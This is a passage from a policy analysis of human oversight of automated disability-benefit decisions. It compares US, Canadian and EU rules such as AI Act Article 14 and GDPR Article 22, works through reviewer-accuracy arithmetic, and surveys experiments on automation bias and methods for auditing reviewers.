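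| Hours of casework before decisions take effect | None required | 5,000 | None specified; 750 if caseworkers decide only the refusals |

The US agency's best option is probably to have caseworkers decide only the 1,500 refusals, but that would be the agency's choice. A new manager could return to monthly checks the following year, and M-25-21 would require no outside approval. To make the same change, a Canadian department at Level III would need an exception, or a new assessment that put the system at Level II.

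Benefits law may give the agency less freedom than OMB does. When Veterans Affairs wants to reduce a veteran's disability compensation, its regulations generally require advance notice, according to the California American Legion, a veterans' group. Staff issue a proposed decision first, then a final one. If similar rules covered the benefit agency, it could not let its model stop a payment the following month without these steps, regardless of what oversight the agency considered suitable.

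Staff can still get a case wrong even with notice and two stages of decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 such cases, or 34 per cent. The errors included incomplete notices and wrong effective dates, so not all would have changed what a veteran received.

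## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A human final decision protects people only if reviewers correct more errors than they add. The earlier calculation of when prior review is worth its cost did not count the errors caseworkers add by overturning correct outputs.

Suppose the benefit agency's model is wrong on 5 per cent of its 10,000 renewals, which makes 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 right ones. If caseworkers overturn 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 2 per cent of the right ones, they correct 200 errors and introduce 190. The agency still makes 490 wrong decisions, 10 fewer than it would without review.

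### How accurate the reviewers have to be

As before, $p$ is the model's error rate and $q$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Let $s$ be the share of *right* outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

$$p \times q > (1 - p) \times s$$

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one for review to reduce the total number of errors. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely.

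| Model's error rate | Wrong outputs overturned | Right outputs overturned | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 5% | 70% | 2% | 350 | 190 | 340 |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 100 | 190 | 590 |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 400 | 180 | 780 |

If a system gets 5 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, reviewers who catch one percentage point more of its errors prevent five wrong decisions, while reviewers who wrongly overrule one percentage point more of its correct outputs add 95. Agencies worry mostly about caseworkers who approve everything, but a few who overrule the system too readily can do as much damage.

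At 6 minutes a file, reviewing all 10,000 takes 1,000 hours, or 100 hours for each of the ten errors removed. At 30 minutes a file, it takes 5,000 hours. If the extra time made no difference to the caseworkers' accuracy, each error removed would take 500 hours. If it instead raised the catch rate to 70 per cent and halved the spoiling rate to 1 per cent, caseworkers would fix 350 decisions and spoil 95, a net reduction of 255 errors at just under 20 hours each. The longer review would then take five times as many hours in total but about a fifth as many per error removed. These rates are assumptions, so an agency would have to measure its own before choosing a review time.

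The total also doesn't distinguish the errors caseworkers fix from those they add. In the earlier example, the model recommends 1,500 refusals and 8,500 renewals, and 300 of the refusals and 200 of the renewals are wrong. At the original rates, caseworkers reverse 120 wrongful refusals. They also overturn 2 per cent of the 8,300 correct renewals, so 166 people lose a benefit they should have kept. Wrongful refusals rise from 300 to 346, even though total errors fall.

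If caseworkers read only the refusals, they still reverse the 120 wrongful ones. They also mistakenly let 24 people keep a benefit they should have lost, and the work takes 150 hours at 6 minutes a file. Real caseworkers may be more reluctant than this example assumes to refuse someone the model would renew. Even so, the example is another reason to doubt that the Canadian rule at Level III should cover renewals. An agency bound by that rule could limit the harm by asking a second caseworker to agree before anyone refuses a recipient against the model's recommendation.

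### What happens when professionals review real advice

The rates of 40 and 2 per cent are invented, and experiments with professionals suggest that real reviewers can do worse on both.

In the experiment closest to the benefit case, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food assistance in California (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*). A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong.

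Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those whose chatbot was 96 to 100 per cent accurate got 76 per cent right, though they would have scored at least 96 per cent by copying every suggestion. On at least a fifth of the questions, they chose another answer even though the chatbot's was right. On the questions that caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

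The caseworkers clearly did better with advice from a good model than without it, but if the model would otherwise decide alone, adding these caseworkers would have made its answers worse. The test was harder than ordinary casework, the participants could not look anything up, and they normally help people apply for benefits rather than decide who gets them. An official with the file open and half an hour to read it would probably reject good advice less often, but a spoiling rate of 2 per cent still looks optimistic.

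*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The results were used to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither characteristic. Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with generic advice, fair advice or none. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

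The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Lenders without advice earned an average of 109 points on a loan of 100. Those with the generic model earned 110, and would have earned 120 if they had followed it every time. The generic model still made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

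The effect on gender is harder to interpret. The report's summary says the generic model introduced a bias against women, while its detailed analysis says the model reduced the professionals' existing bias against men. The 120 points may also make the model look better than it is, because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, not automation bias. Participants favoured applicants who matched their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when it shared those preferences. A caseworker who already doubts claims about chronic pain might likewise question the model when it renews such a claim and trust it when it refuses one.

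Specialists also make both kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and the other 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

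Reviewers may be especially likely to leave errors uncorrected when those errors hurt the person concerned. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the correct one if the researchers had labelled the score as AI-generated rather than human. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is also a harsh error, though grading an essay is very different from reading a medical file.

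Experience helps reviewers catch a system's errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

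Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a study in which loan evaluators improved on an algorithm that was already highly accurate. They seldom disagreed with it, and their disagreements tended to be in cases where it had made a mistake. In the terms used above, their $s$ was very low, as it must be for review to improve accuracy when $p$ is small.

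### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made *solely* by a machine, 14 relied on the discretion of officials, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green placed Canada's directive among the 14. Green interprets the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform the role that any of these policies gives them.

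Green's second, more original criticism is that requiring human review makes matters worse if the review doesn't work, because it gives a faulty system legitimacy. An agency can admit that its algorithm makes mistakes and still justify adopting it by saying that an official will make the final decision.

Green's main example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. But if the score can change sentences, judges have to correct its errors, and the court had no evidence that they could.

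The rule also shifts blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor work by the investigators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the department's leaders had decided to use such a system.

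Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate and show that the planned human oversight works. The agency would test person and algorithm together in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the algorithm, and would keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report.

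A recent trial shows why such tests are useful. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Colorado's labour department on a tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff rated the tool highly, and their work with it was better than the department's past work. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, staff who used the tool did no better and no faster than colleagues without it, although it may have made their work more consistent. An agency that relied only on staff opinions and a before-and-after comparison would have concluded that the tool worked.

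Green overstates how uniformly bad reviewers are, given the loan evaluators and the studies of experts on familiar tasks. But the proposal needs only the weaker claim that an agency can't know in advance whether its reviewers will help, which the experiments support well. Requiring public approval for every system is harder to defend, because an elected body that had to approve each of the hundreds of high-impact uses in US agencies might soon start signing without reading, like an overworked caseworker.

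The disability benefit agency could meet the first part of Green's test fairly cheaply. Before launch, it could give caseworkers several hundred old files with settled outcomes, some with the model's recommendation and some without. It would then know whether caseworkers with the model do better than caseworkers alone and better than the model alone.

### Three replies to Green

Human review can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article on fairness and the EU AI Act, treats human involvement as a normative and political choice, which a society might keep even if machines could do all the checking. A recipient who is refused can ask an official for reasons, and a court or a manager can question that official. This is a good argument for making a named person answerable for each decision, but a weaker one for choosing a caseworker who has six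 minutes per file and controls neither the model nor the workload. The deputy head who approved the system is better placed to answer for its error rate.

Discretion in unusual cases is a better reason for human review. The arithmetic holds only if each file has a right answer that someone can find. But the law sometimes leaves the answer to an official's judgment, as with the recipient who missed a deadline while in hospital. A model trained on past renewals can be highly accurate by its own measure and still handle that case badly. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report from a research institute in Berlin, similarly finds human judgment indispensable when a loan application is ambiguous.

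Green mostly agrees with this. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would keep humans deciding by default and add an algorithm only if research showed a benefit. But people who see an algorithm's output tend to give more weight to the factors it highlights, so a caseworker who starts from the recommendation may never consider the unusual fact. It would be safer to send unusual files to a caseworker without a recommendation. Since the model may miss these files and recipients can often identify them, the renewal form could ask whether anything out of the ordinary has happened. A "yes" would take the file out of the model's queue.

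The third reply is that poor review often results from poor design, which agencies can change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One promising change is to have caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites evidence that this improves results, but doubts that any design or training can remove the problem entirely. The tumour experiment supports that doubt, since the experts gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgments. Even so, recording a first decision is worth the extra minute, because it lets the agency see whether the recommendation changed the caseworker's mind and whether the change was for the better.

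### Checks on the reviewers

In 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor followed its report on human oversight with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but most of its items would suit any agency. Several of them produce the numbers needed for the arithmetic.

The checklist includes the override rate and the error detection rate as measures for managers to track. The override rate is easy to calculate but does not show on its own whether the overrides were correct. In the original example, caseworkers override 390 outputs, or 3.9 per cent. The rate would be the same if they corrected 350 wrong outputs and changed 40 correct ones to wrong, which would be an excellent result. To tell the two cases apart, the agency has to fill in all four cells of this table.

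| | Model was wrong | Model was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker overrode | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Caseworker accepted | 300 | 9,310 | 9,610 |

The override records that Canada has proposed to require would supply only the total of the first row. To fill in the rest, a second caseworker has to decide some of the files again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. If the agency rechecked all 390 overrides and a tenth of the accepted outputs, it would expect to find about 30 errors in the accepted sample, which implies about 300 among all accepted outputs. It could then estimate that caseworkers catch 200 of 500 errors. Rechecking these 1,351 files at half an hour each would take about 675 hours. The agency should also count refusals and renewals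 separately, because a combined total can hide harm.

**Time per case.** The agency should compare the time caseworkers have for each file with the time it takes to review one. In a shift of seven and a half hours, a caseworker can read 15 files at 30 minutes each or 75 at 6 minutes. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during review. An average can hide very short reviews, so an auditor should also look at the fastest decisions. If a third of the refusals took under a minute each and the medical reports run to ten pages, the caseworkers did not read the reports in those cases. A long time on screen is much weaker evidence that a caseworker did read the file, since they may have been away from the screen.

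**Seeded errors.** The agency can add test files with wrong recommendations to the normal queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. The EDPS recommends regular exercises of this kind, provided they don't affect anyone's case or the reviewers' performance. It suggests recording both accuracy and speed. If caseworkers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge a team over several months, but not to compare individual caseworkers.

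The choice of test files matters as much as their number. A recommendation to refuse a recipient because of somebody else's medical report is too easy to spot. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. The tests should therefore include plausible errors with very high or very low scores, where the model is most likely to sway the decision. Seeded files are less useful for measuring how often caseworkers overturn correct outputs. If caseworkers overturned 2 per cent of them, 50 correct files would produce one such case on average, so the rechecked overrides are a better source.

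Reviewers need written authority to override the system, and the checklist asks for it in the task description, but it may not be enough. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices sent.

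An auditor can look for the same problem by comparing the steps required to accept and to reject a recommendation. If accepting takes one click, and rejecting takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a busy caseworker will accept. Some agencies impose such conditions to prevent careless overrides, which is a reasonable aim given how harmful a high spoiling rate is. Asking for a short reason whether the caseworker accepts or rejects would serve that aim without favouring the model. The auditor should also ask caseworkers privately what happened the last time they disagreed with a recommendation. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

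The EDPS also recommends periodically testing staff without the system. These tests show whether staff can still decide files if the model fails or the agency has to switch it off. Together with the rechecked files, the results also show whether the agency needs the model, the caseworkers or both.

An agency should change its process if the results are poor. If caseworkers catch few errors, it can give them more time or have them read only the refusals. If they catch many, the model itself may be the problem. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

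### What Canada's AI Register shows about the human role

Outsiders need some of these figures to judge whether human review protects anyone, but governments publish very few of them. In April 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences* examined all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI Register, released in November 2025. About 86 per cent of the systems are meant for public servants, so how most of the systems work depends largely on what public servants do with the output.

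The entries describe technical capabilities and expected savings in some detail but include very little about the people involved. Departments rarely explain how they train staff to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Many entries don't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification, where some errors are inevitable. One of the more serious examples is a border agency tool that searches 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry gives almost no information on how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or must search the person flagged.

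Some entries do state that a person makes the final decision, as with a tool that supports security screening. That doesn't show how often officers disagree with the tool or whether they are right when they do. Chinook, the software at issue in *Haghshenas*, doesn't appear in the register under that name.

The study covers only what departments wrote down and includes no observation of staff at work. A department with an empty entry may have excellent reviewers. The register's format partly explains the empty entries, since its fields cover matters such as the vendor, the data sources and the intended users. Four more fields would help: whether a person reviews each output before it takes effect, how many minutes they have, how often they override it, and what share of seeded or sampled errors they caught in the past year. If a department could not fill in the last field, readers of the register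 would at least see the blank.

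## Where the EU AI Act fixes the moment of human decision

Only a few situations under the EU AI Act require a person to act before a decision takes effect, and nearly all involve biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. For other high-risk AI systems, including those that decide on benefits, the Act requires human oversight but doesn't specify when a person must look at an individual case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives someone whose benefit depends on a model a better claim to a human decision, although national legislation can take that claim away.

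### The general duty to oversee a system in use

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026. The amendments of that month left the article unchanged.

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That period is the system's working life, which may be years. If caseworkers at the benefit agency check a sample of letters every month, they oversee the model while it is in use, even though every decision in the sample has already taken effect.

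Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The word "prevent" favours prior review, because a caseworker who finds a wrongful refusal in June can't prevent the loss of April's payment. But an agency could argue that correcting errors quickly minimises the risk.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A model that refuses renewals without a caseworker is highly autonomous, a wrong refusal can cost a disabled person months of income, and the recipients depend on the agency. A monthly sample looks inadequate on all three grounds. But Article 14(3) sets no threshold above which a person must decide first, and the agency might reduce the risk just as much by continuing payments until an appeal ends as by requiring a person to decide.

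Article 14(4) lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

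A caseworker can disregard a recommendation only before acting on it, but can reverse a refusal months after the letter went out. Article 14 lists both abilities, so the list doesn't settle when the human decides. A stop button prevents the model from sending more letters but doesn't recall those already sent. The provider must build in these abilities or make them possible, but Article 14 doesn't oblige anyone to use them on a given file.

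The best textual argument for prior review is that the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. Caseworkers can't make that choice for a file they haven't seen before the model decides it. The agency might answer that caseworkers can remove groups of files from the model's queue in advance, such as those of recipients in hospital. That would give them some control over particular situations without having to read all 10,000 files.

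Other wording suggests that the legislature expected some high-risk systems to decide alone. Article 14(4) singles out automation bias in systems that support decisions "to be taken by natural persons", which implies that other high-risk systems make decisions themselves. The European Commission's *Article 26* is clearer, because it requires deployers to inform people about Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. If a human had to make every final decision, no system could lawfully make decisions, only assist in making them.

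Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency would breach this duty if it assigned oversight to a clerk who was not allowed to overturn a refusal. But the article doesn't specify how many people deployers need or when those people must act, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

That freedom is limited because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require a caseworker to confirm each refusal before the letter goes out, an agency that sends refusals automatically breaks the law. Automatic refusals don't break this rule if the instructions require only a monthly sample to be reviewed. The provider's instructions can therefore determine when a human reviews a decision. A benefit agency that builds the model itself is both provider and deployer,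 so it writes the instructions it must follow.

The agency must at least put its choice in writing. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in that assessment how they will carry out human oversight. The agency must also report the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. The authority could then ask the agency why its caseworkers see refusals only after payments have stopped.

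### Biometric identification and the courts

The Act is more specific about timing in the places below.

| Provision | Where it applies | What must happen first | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm the identification before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 5(3) | Police use of real-time identification in public places | An adverse decision needs some basis besides the system's output | 2 February 2025 |
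| Article 26(10) | Police use of identification from recorded material | An adverse decision needs some basis besides the system's output | 2 December 2027 |
| Recital 61 | Courts | A human makes the final decision, but the recital is not binding | No separate date |

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose national law lets a football stadium use cameras to recognise banned supporters. Before a steward turns someone away, two people must confirm that the face on camera belongs to the person on the list. Under Recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and a record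 in the system's logs may be enough to show that both checks took place.

Article 14(5) is the Act's clearest rule on timing, but it requires the two people only to confirm the identification, not to decide what happens next. Once they have confirmed the match, an automatic gate could refuse entry without breaching the rule. Canada's rule at Levels III and IV, by contrast, covers the decision itself.

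The two-person check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use remote biometric identification in these fields, so the exception could cover most government uses. A police force can't exempt itself, however, because the exception must be set out in law.

Articles 5(3) and 26(10) prohibit decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person if they are "based solely on" the output of a biometric system. Article 5(3) covers live identification by police in places open to the public, and Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded material. Both are weaker than the two-person check. An officer who arrests someone because of a match and a similar jacket has not relied solely on the match. Neither article expressly requires the additional basis to come from a human,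 so a hit in a second database might be enough on a literal reading.

The same articles also require a judge or another authority to approve the use of the system in an investigation, but that authority doesn't check whether a particular match is correct. For recorded material, police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they use the system for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

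Recital 61 comes closest to Canada's rule. It says that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they can't create duties that the articles don't contain. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law. Such systems must comply with Article 14 on human oversight, but no article repeats the recital's sentence about the final decision. A person sentenced by software would probably rely on the right to a fair trial instead.

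These provisions show that the legislature could specify the moment of human review when it wanted to. Article 14(5) introduces the two-person check with the words "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures don't include confirming every output before anyone acts on it. This isn't conclusive, because the paragraph would still add a second person if Article 14 already required one person to confirm each output. But the bans in Articles 5(3) and 26(10) would add little if a human already had to make every decision based on a high-risk system.

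### Which tools at the benefit agency are high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list invalidity benefits among those covered. The disability benefit model therefore falls under Annex III.

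In the European Commission's view, a person's involvement can't change a system's purpose, so whether the model decides or only recommends has no effect on whether that purpose is in Annex III. In *Essential Services*, a page of examples from the draft, the Commission classifies as high-risk a system that assesses claims for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler.

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is in Annex III. The idea is that some tools do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

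- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The provider itself decides whether a condition applies. It must document its reasons, give that documentation to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare the assessment of that case.

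None of the conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation or behaviour. The benefit model uses medical reports to predict whether someone still qualifies, which is almost certainly profiling, so the agency couldn't exempt it by calling its output "preparatory".

The agency might also use simpler tools around the model. The next table applies the Commission's draft examples to them.

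| Tool | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decides renewals | High-risk | It grants or ends a benefit |
| Recommends renewal or refusal to a caseworker | High-risk | It evaluates a person's eligibility |
| Flags possible fraud for a caseworker to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Assesses files and ranks them when staff are short | High-risk | The ranking affects when people get their money |
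| Sends each file to the right office | Outside Annex III | It determines only who assesses the file |
| Translates medical letters | Exempt under Article 6(3) | It doesn't evaluate the claim |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt under Article 6(3) | The caseworker must still review the relevant information in the reports |

The last exemption is hard to accept fully, because a summary that omits one sentence about a fluctuating condition could determine the result, and a caseworker with five minutes per file may read nothing else. The exemption depends on the caseworker going back to the reports, but once the tool is exempt, Articles 14 and 26 no longer require the agency to ensure this. The US Office of Personnel Management's approach to hiring tools has the same weakness, because it relies on human review to take them out of the high-impact category.

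Under the draft guidelines, the agency could not avoid the high-risk rules just by splitting its model into several modules that together influenced a decision, because the European Commission would classify them as a single system. A summary tool that fed its text into the recommendation model would then be part of a high-risk system, even if it would be exempt on its own.

The Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system because, as the European Commission notes, some don't meet its definition of AI. A program that only applies rules written by people generally doesn't, so the agency could let such a program stop payments without any duty under Article 14. The GDPR does not distinguish between AI and other software in this way.

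### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition in principle, so an agency must comply even if no recipient invokes the right. Granting a benefit has legal effects just as refusing one does, so the article covers all 10,000 renewals.

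The prohibition doesn't apply if a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A benefit renewal isn't a contract, and consent is seldom freely given when someone needs the money, so an agency that wants to fully automate renewals would realistically need a law authorising it.

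Some countries have laws that allow fully automated decisions. In Germany, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code lets social security authorities issue them when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. That condition is better suited to a payment based on someone's age and income than to a prediction about whether a person is still disabled. Article 22(4) of the GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data. It allows them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and requires suitable safeguards in either case.

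If a law authorises the model to decide, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer guarantees that a human acts first. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person affected can at least obtain human intervention and contest the result, though in practice this may happen after the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Recital 71 includes human intervention among them, but a right to ask for a caseworker afterwards might be enough.

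Without such a law, the agency has to involve a person in each decision, and a signature alone isn't enough. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This resembles the minimum that a human final decision arguably requires in Canada, but in the EU it follows from the word "solely".

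In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on where in a process the decision is made (*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

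The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender couldn't, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

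If the benefit agency's caseworkers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the score may already be the decision by the time they sign. The agency would then need an exception under Article 22, even though a person signed every letter.

SCHUFA involved two organisations, and the court did not rule on a score that an agency produces and uses itself. The gap that worried the court is smaller there, because the agency can explain both the score and the refusal. But the court interpreted "decision" broadly and wanted to prevent organisations from circumventing Article 22, so the ruling probably also covers an agency that adds a quick signature to avoid the article.

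The court didn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a recommendation. As with override rates, a high rate of agreement proves little on its own. In the earlier example, the model recommended 1,500 refusals, and 300 were wrong. Caseworkers who caught every error would accept 1,200, or 80 per cent. If caseworkers instead accepted 1,470, or 98 per cent, the agency would struggle to deny that they drew strongly on the recommendations. An agency that doesn't know how many recommendations are wrong could run the hidden-score test suggested for US agencies.

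Article 22 is therefore a firmer basis than Article 14 for requiring a caseworker to decide each renewal before it takes effect. However, a member state's law can authorise the model to decide alone if that law includes adequate safeguards, so Article 22 leaves more to national law than Canada's directive leaves to departments.

### Guidance on timing and the dates for compliance

No EU guidelines yet explain when the person overseeing a high-risk system must act. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and the Commission says in them that separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems will follow. It also says that the draft guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the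 consultation on the draft.

The forthcoming guidelines are the obvious place to address timing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the duties in Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could therefore explain how a provider's design and an agency's staffing should fit together. The regulation sets no deadline for this part of the guidance. Useful guidelines would include examples, such as a benefit refusal, and specify whether a person must review the decision before it takes effect.

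Technical standards are also late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). If the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard might recommend that a human confirm an output before it takes effect, but providers could still comply with Article 14 in another way. A standard couldn't turn a general duty of oversight into a rule that a human makes every final decision.

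The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays to standards, guidance and national authorities. The benefit model is a stand-alone system, so Articles 14 and 26 apply to it from 2 December 2027. The postponement did not cover the bans in Article 5, so the police must already comply with Article 5(3).

The high-risk rules apply to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off for existing systems, 2 August 2026. An official should follow the amended regulation, which ties the cut-off to the postponed start of the high-risk rules.

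The launch date could therefore matter a great deal to recipients. If the benefit agency puts its model into service on 1 November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until August 2030 to comply with Articles 14 and 26. At 10,000 renewals a year, the model could process about 27,500 files in those 33 months. If the agency waits until January 2028, it must comply from the first letter. Article 22 of the GDPR applies either way, so an agency that launches early and has no law authorising automated decisions still needs a caseworker who genuinely decides each renewal.

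## What the Canadian and US rules suggest for reading Article 14

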